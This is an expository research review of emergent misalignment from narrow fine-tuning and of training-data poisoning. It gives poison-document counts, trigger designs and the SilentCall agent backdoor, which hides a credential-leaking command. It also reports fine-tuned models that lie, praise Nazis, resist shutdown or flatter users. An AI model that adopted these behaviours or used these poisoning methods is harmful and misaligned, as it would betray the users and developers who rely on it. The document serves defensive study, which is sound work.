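The best-known case of narrow-to-broad generalisation predates the bird experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

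The same insecure code also did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. On the Bayesian account, the request explains the code, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

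### How much bad data it takes

Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained models on smaller sets of insecure code. Models trained on 500 different examples were much less misaligned than those trained on 6,000, even when the smaller set was repeated to match the total amount of training. As with the descriptions of invented chatbots, repeating examples did not make up for having fewer different ones.

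*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports tests on GPT-4o that varied the share of bad answers in a fixed total of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The model's "toxic persona" feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad answers, when the model's own answers still looked normal.

These thresholds depend on how one tests the model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation, rather than with secure code. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data. Misalignment rose to 25.0% for that model and nearly as much, to 22.3%,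 for one trained on only 20% insecure code. With this instruction, even models trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers.

The cue can also be a topic. In another dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. GPT-4o trained on a version with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. None were misaligned when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

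The form of the data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Only the two rewrites into code moved the data away from the conversational style of the test questions, so a mismatch with the test cannot be the only reason for the drop.

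The number of bad examples needed to make a model misaligned therefore varies. Thousands were typical in these experiments, but 90 biographical answers can be enough if they all point to one notorious person. Wrong answers also don't have to look malicious to cause misalignment. Training a model against facts it represents as true can have a similar effect, and in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

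### Models in which the effect fails to appear

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, so they trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and measured only the difference between them. They tested the models by having them complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

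GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) did so in both runs. Three others did so in one run, and the remaining seven showed no significant effect. Larger models tended to be affected more, with a correlation of 0.67, but size does not fully explain the effect, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is the same size and was affected in only one run.

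Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to abusive language, on questions outside the subject of the training data. Scores range from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result).

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
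| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because the largest model here has 70 billion parameters and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only above 200 billion. Each model had just one run per dataset. Ministral's high score may also partly reflect lost ability, since it did worse on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning too.

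The two newest models have the lowest scores. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may be because the low-rank adapter had less influence on it than on the other models, rather than because of better safety training. Most of its layers pass information between tokens by a mechanism that the adapter did not modify.

A model can also change without failing the usual test. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight original questions, but their discrimination score still rose by 0.18. So "2 of 12" is the number of models that failed one test, and another test could give a different number.

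### Sports teams and political opinions

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly without giving it a coherent character. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name a favourite sports team, one on 99 answers naming teams from the American South and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and asked both to rate their support for nine political causes and institutions from 0 to 9.

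Both fine-tuned models moved away from the original, but in much the same way. They more strongly supported both gun rights, usually a conservative position, and abortion, usually a liberal one. The original model rated gay marriage 9 out of 9 almost every time, while both fine-tuned models sometimes rated it 1.

When Terry asked the models to explain such answers, some explanations supported the answers and others contradicted them. The southern model once followed its rating of 1 with "Marriage equality is a basic human right". The coastal model explained a rating on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

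These models probably did not infer a regional identity. The original model usually says that it has no personal opinions, and about 100 examples of stating a preference may have taught it to give one on any subject. Four passes over such short answers may also have made it less coherent, which would make its ratings vary more at random. A third model, trained to name a favourite food, would help to distinguish these effects from any effect of sport. The same caution applies to the many experiments similar to the bird one. A change in unrelated answers shows that the training affected more than its own subject, but to show that the model adopted a persona, the answers also have to be consistent with one another.

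### What a filter can see

Developers often screen training data by checking whether each example is harmful. None of the 90 examples in the biography dataset is harmful on its own, but together they can identify a person. Suppose that each answer fits one in five of a million well-known people, independently of the others. Any single answer then fits 200,000 people, but eight combined leave only two or three candidates. A filter that checks one example at a time misses this because it never evaluates the answers together.

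Someone can read a whole dataset and still not foresee how it will change a model's behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours. In one dataset, the examples are everyday questions with no sign of distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

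For 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%. If only the behaviour the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. Part of the language model's advantage came from often answering that the fine-tuned model would resist being shut down, which was true for two-thirds of the datasets.

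The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary data has hidden effects. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the model again. But 72% of the datasets also worked on all five other models they tried. The problem can also arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a dataset of business skills made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company discovered only after release.

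Developers can also test the trained model, or look inside it for signals like the toxic persona feature. But an inductive backdoor is harder to test for than an ordinary one, because even reading all the training data would give a tester no reason to try the year 1984.

### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Across the seven runs with misalignment, these copies had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven.

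Finding no significant misalignment in a model does not show that it has none, especially when the researchers choose the latest copy that passes. The remedy also worked much less well on bad medical advice. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could learn 90% of it and stay aligned. This is partly because the alignment test covers harm and safety, which are close to what models learn from bad medical advice. OpenAI does not provide copies of GPT-4o from the middle of training, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

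Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come to a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, with many different settings, and compared the rate of unsafe answers inside the training subject (p_in) with the rate in another subject (p_out). The results fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

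The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Stopping training earlier or changing the learning rate moved a model along the line but hardly changed the line. When these changes made the behaviour spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned less of it.

The table shows what this means with an invented value of −1 for α.

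| Unsafe answers in the training subject | Elsewhere, if β = 0.6 | Elsewhere, if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 41% | 31% |
| 99% | 65% | 47% |

Near the top of the range, a small drop in the trained behaviour brings a much larger drop elsewhere. With a slope of 0.6, reducing the trained behaviour from 99% to 90% cuts the spread from 65% to 41%. This may be part of the reason early stopping seemed to sacrifice so little of the trained behaviour for insecure code, although the two studies measured different things. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment usually grew as the training error fell. They varied how the learning rate changed over time, but found no model that had learned its bad financial advice equally well and was clearly better aligned.

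Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread with a lower slope when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. This held for all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to do-it-yourself advice, for example, the slope was 0.37 instead of 0.63. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. The result for unsafe behaviour complicates the Bayesian account, because it suggests that which persona is "simpler" depends on which weights can change.

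### Explaining the behaviour away

In inoculation prompting, developers keep the bad examples in the training data but add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction before people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, while the models still learned the narrow task. In Bayesian terms, the instruction explains the bad answers, so they are weaker evidence that the model has a bad character in general.

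Inoculation also gives the model a new cue for the persona. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the diluted biography data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this instruction, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, even in the unusual format. With it, all but one, for which the inoculation had failed, did so almost every time, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. Some also did so after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", so the models apparently responded more to the wording than to the meaning. Another inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar instructions brought the persona back.

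*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to find such cues. A prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal state while reading it is closer to its state during the inoculated training. Similarity in internal state predicted a cue's strength better than similarity in text did.

Cues can also still trigger misaligned answers after other remedies. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 small batches of secure code seemed to repair a misaligned GPT-4o, lowering its misalignment score to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues gave a similar model 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, and it too looked normal on the standard questions. But when told to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often as without that instruction, though only 0.41% of the time. *Narrow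 Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice stayed misaligned even when the training data included ordinary chat from the start.

Some changes weaken the cues. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, that prompt later brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that putting the instruction into an earlier stage of training also helps. The misalignment rate outside the training subject fell from 0.41 to 0.17, about as low as with ordinary inoculation prompting. A developer who uses any of these methods should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble the training data and the inoculation prompt,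 as well as with neutral questions.

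## Poisoned documents in large training sets

Developers choose their fine-tuning data, but nobody reads every web page in a pretraining corpus, so an outsider has a better chance of planting text there. The planted text is mixed with billions of ordinary tokens, which protect the model better if an attacker needs a certain share of the corpus than if a certain number of documents is enough.

### From a percentage to a number

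Earlier research assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. One study of pretraining attacks, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data for models of every size. Developers train larger models on more text, commonly about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters would train on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion. If poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, 0.1% comes to about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. If attackers did need a fixed share, a large corpus would therefore be a good defence.

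Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. They used four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) with the usual amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of the eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and ran each setup with three random seeds.

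The trigger was supposed to make the model write gibberish, so the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so a perplexity of 50 means that the tokens are as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely ones. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

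The 250 documents average about 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in total. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, a share about 22 times smaller than for the smallest model, but the attack was not clearly less effective. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the attack was similarly successful once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned documents.

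This is strong evidence against the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, but 250 documents is not a universal threshold. Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned documents in the main experiment, and their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, a small fraction of the tens of trillions used to train today's leading models. The backdoor was also a simple behaviour, and the poisoned documents contained direct examples of it.

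### Different behaviours need different counts

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also taught GPT-3.5 the switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the trigger worked more than 80% of the time once the data included somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

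They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with n for the total number of examples and β for the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Raising it by a factor of 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

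A more complicated behaviour took more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to work as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent also ran a command that sent out the user's credentials, without mentioning this in its reply. Across 161 training runs, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

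No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up almost half the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore "near-constant" only as the dataset grows, and it still changes with the behaviour, the model and the training settings.

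### Why clean text may not dilute the poison

One likely reason is that most clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in which a certain phrase comes before gibberish. If the phrase occurs nowhere else, gibberish always follows it, however large the corpus is. If the phrase also occurs in one ordinary document in 100,000, the number of ordinary uses grows with the corpus. The numbers in this table are invented.

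| Ordinary documents | Gibberish after a phrase found nowhere else | Gibberish after a phrase with ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 250 of 250 (100%) | 250 of 350 (71%) |
| 200 million | 250 of 250 (100%) | 250 of 2,250 (11%) |

On this account, an attacker who uses a rare trigger needs enough poisoned documents for the model to learn the link, but few clean documents contain the trigger and weaken that link. An attacker who uses a common phrase would need more poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues used only rare triggers, so they did not test the prediction about common phrases.

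The SilentCall experiments fit the account in a different way, because their ordinary examples taught the model when not to run the hidden command. These examples had earlier dates and did not contain the command. When there were at least as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors activated at most 2% of the time without the trigger. When there were more poisoned examples than ordinary ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

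Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because 250 documents also worked when the researchers kept the model the same size and changed only the amount of clean text.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical reason why the poisoned share of the training data might matter less than expected. They study a two-class classifier where an attacker takes a share π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a trigger direction, and gives them the other class's label. In a linear classifier, training on these points tilts the boundary by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger also shifts a point by α in the trigger direction, so the push towards the wrong class is proportional to πα². If the classifier can also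 learn a squared feature that lines up with the trigger, the push is proportional to πα⁴.

To keep the push constant as the share π shrinks, the linear classifier needs a trigger strength proportional to π^(−1/2), while the feature-learning one needs only π^(−1/4). For the 22-fold drop in share between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times stronger in the first case and 2.2 times stronger in the second, but they did not strengthen theirs. The theory can therefore explain a weak dependence on share, but not why they found hardly any. It also describes only a single artificial neuron, although Seddik and Seddik found the same advantage for feature learning in networks that classify images.

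### Packing and timing

If 250 poisoned documents fall in 250 different batches, they influence 250 adjustments to the weights. A batch in Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments held 1,024 documents, so an attacker could in principle fit all 250 into one batch and influence only one adjustment. The researchers tested less concentrated versions, in which poisoned documents made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained any. The higher this share was, the more poisoned documents the attack needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour.

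For a given number of poisoned documents, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference. The stage of pretraining did not matter much either. With the learning rate held constant, four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,100 documents, were enough for a high success rate early, halfway through and near the end of Pythia's training. An outsider cannot normally control where documents land in a huge shuffled corpus, so the most realistic case is that poisoned documents are spread thinly and at random. Each document also has the most effect when spread this way.

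In fine-tuning, order mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, later clean training mostly removed the backdoor, and its success rate fell close to zero after 100,000 examples. At the end, about 100 poisoned examples worked well with a constant learning rate, but the attack failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. Twenty examples could work at the start but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but it shows that the effect of a given number of poisoned examples depends on when they appear in training.

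### What survives later training

Further pretraining on clean text weakened the Pythia backdoor slowly. In one test, each doubling of the amount of clean training reduced the backdoor's success by about the same amount. At first, the model also sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this while much of the real backdoor remained, which could help an attacker because a tester would be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

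None of the 72 models trained from scratch went through safety training. As a substitute, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5, where the backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. But this training directly opposed the attacker's chosen behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot target it as directly.

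In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning in a more realistic training sequence. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer, through fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

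The table shows results with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, using the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request | Rare trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
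| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The later stages did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. All three sizes trained on the same amount of data, so the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% came from model size alone. This trend is worrying, though even the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, is still small.

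Even a poisoning rate of 0.1% also requires about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried lower rates with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare trigger. Success was 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% in the run they used for comparison, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The last two figures come from one run each, on about 1,000 prompts, so they differ by only about six prompts. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, so the success rate per attempt behind the 1.4% figure could be as low as 0.04%.

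Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was more complicated and had to persist through all of the later training. These runs cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more for agents, because the corpus stayed the same size and the two fell together.

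### Damage to general quality

A backdoor leaves the model's ordinary answers alone, but an attacker might instead want to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power of the poisoning rate ε:

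Δ ≈ C ε^a

General damage depends by definition on the share of training documents that are corrupted. If an attacker adds a fixed number of corrupted documents, this damage shrinks as the corpus grows, though the same number might still be enough to create a backdoor.

The exponent a determines how quickly the increase in loss shrinks as the amount of poison, ε, decreases. Halder and colleagues found values of a that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. This is surprising because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. A well-trained model is near a minimum of the loss. A small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

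Their explanation assumes that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. Suppose training limits the influence of any example beyond a threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more information from rare examples but also gives poison more influence. If the lost information shrinks as τ^(−β) and the influence of poison grows as ετ^γ, the two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The remaining error is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and squaring it gives a loss exponent of 2β/(β+γ), which need not be a whole number.

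In the solvable model, q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is 2 − 2/q if the training examples far outnumber the dimensions of the data, and q/(q+2) if the two numbers grow in proportion. The table shows what these exponents mean for q = 3.

| Case | Exponent | Effect of cutting the poisoning rate 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth valley | 2 | Damage falls 10,000-fold |
| Examples vastly outnumber dimensions | 1.33 | Damage falls about 460-fold |
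| Examples and dimensions grow in proportion | 0.6 | Damage falls about 16-fold |

Simulations of the solvable model matched the predicted exponents. The link to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a finite time acts like the threshold. Their language-model runs also used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies, so it is unclear whether the same power law holds at 0.0001%.

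### False claims that need no trigger

A false claim in training data can do harm without a trigger or any loss in the model's general quality. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack in a *Nature Medicine* study. They found that a small amount of false medical information in a popular training dataset could produce a model that endangers patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet.

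Researchers quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* say they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The articles cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The articles made up 0.001% of the corpus, but they must have been a much larger share of the text about vaccines. For a claim about one subject, the share of text on that subject may matter more than the share of the whole corpus.

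NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that standard medical benchmarks did not identify the poisoned models. The team therefore proposed checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between, for example, drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful output and had an F1 score of 85.7%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The F1 score combines the share of harmful output caught with the share of flags that are correct, so these figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. If harmful statements are rarer in ordinary use than in the test, a larger share of flags would be false.

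This kind of output check has an advantage over searching for poison because it works the same way whether a false statement came from an attack or an honest mistake. But it can only check claims that the graph covers, and a hospital would have to keep the graph up to date.

Opinions are harder to check. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on planted statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same statement with the companies' names swapped.

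The number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the reported poisoning rates because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The table compares two models with similar numbers of poisoned tokens but a tenfold difference in poisoning rate.

| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase in the attacker's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
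| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The number of poisoned documents predicts the effect much better than their share of the training set does here, even without a trigger. This seems to conflict with the idea that clean text on the same subject counteracts the poison, because a larger corpus should contain more ordinary comparisons of Boeing and Airbus. The larger model may have offset this effect by learning more from each example. Separating these explanations would require training models of one size on corpora of several sizes.

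The preferences faded when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. In the agent experiments, larger models retained more of the backdoor. The two studies tested different effects, since a backdoor does not affect the ordinary answers through which clean fine-tuning can change a preference. Neither study supports a general rule that larger models retain more or less of the poisoning's effect.

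### Can outsiders get text into a corpus?

These experiments put the poison straight into the training data. A real outsider has to publish it somewhere, then hope that a developer collects it and does not filter it out. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for comments on web pages by multiplying three figures:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, had a comment section.
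- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from those pages.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. They replaced existing comments in archived copies of pages rather than posting on real websites. A live attack would face moderators and spam filters, so the true rate could be much lower. They also used the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset, and the rate could be higher for a developer with weaker ones.

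Their comparison with the 250-document result also overstates what an attacker could achieve. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would have much less effect than 250 full documents.

Attackers cannot use online advertisements to poison training data, because the text that crawlers extract from web pages does not include them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. For datasets that list only web addresses, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. These estimates make it plausible that attackers could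 get poisoned data into training sets, but they do not show that anyone has poisoned a leading language model this way.

An attacker may not need access to training. Many AI systems search for documents when a user asks a question and put them in the prompt. If one of those documents is false, the model can give a false answer even though its weights have not changed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack on such a system that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. Those documents have to be in the collection that the system searches and match the question, but they do not have to teach the model anything, so their number is not comparable to the 250 documents in pretraining.

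Deleting the documents ends a retrieval attack, but a poisoned model may need retraining. Retrieval attacks also take effect immediately and can change from day to day. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that hostile instructions in retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for medical tools that look things up or act on a user's behalf.

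### Filters, records and detectors

If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to be extremely thorough. One that removes 99% of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if an attacker plants 25,000. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested were not designed to detect poison. They passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so they mostly removed low-quality pages of both kinds.

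A more selective defense is to have a language model rephrase web text before training on it, as some developers do. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Rephrasing would therefore probably stop the gibberish backdoor but let through much of the kind of misinformation used in the medical study.

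Provenance records, which show where each document came from, could help developers give less weight to anonymous text. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, treating comments separately from the main text of a page, flagging pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. To show that an expired site had a new owner, a provenance record would need to include the date and the change of ownership as well as the web address.

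Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to detect poison after training. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. Pallakonda and colleagues also could not tell their poisoned agents from clean ones using benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that fine-tuning on poisoned medical data hardly affects benchmark scores but noticeably shifts the weights, which might help to expose an attack.

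Three other methods did detect the backdoor in the SilentCall experiments:

- **Comparing weights.** An auditor trains a clean model with the same recipe and compares its weights with those of the suspect model. This is practical for a site that distributes models, but not for most users.
- **Random sampling.** Making the model's choice of words more random sometimes brings out the hidden command without the trigger. In one test, this happened on 1.28% of ordinary prompts, or about one in 78, so the tester needs many prompts and a way to recognise a malicious command.
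- **Checking commands before they run.** A small classifier flags suspicious commands, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies the most serious ones.

The last method needs no access to the weights or the training data. In the test, it caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. But the test repeated a single malicious command in different conversations, so the perfect score shows only that the surrounding conversation did not hide that command. The false-alarm rate is more informative because the legitimate commands varied. Command checking also cannot catch a backdoor that only changes what a model writes, such as the false medical claims.
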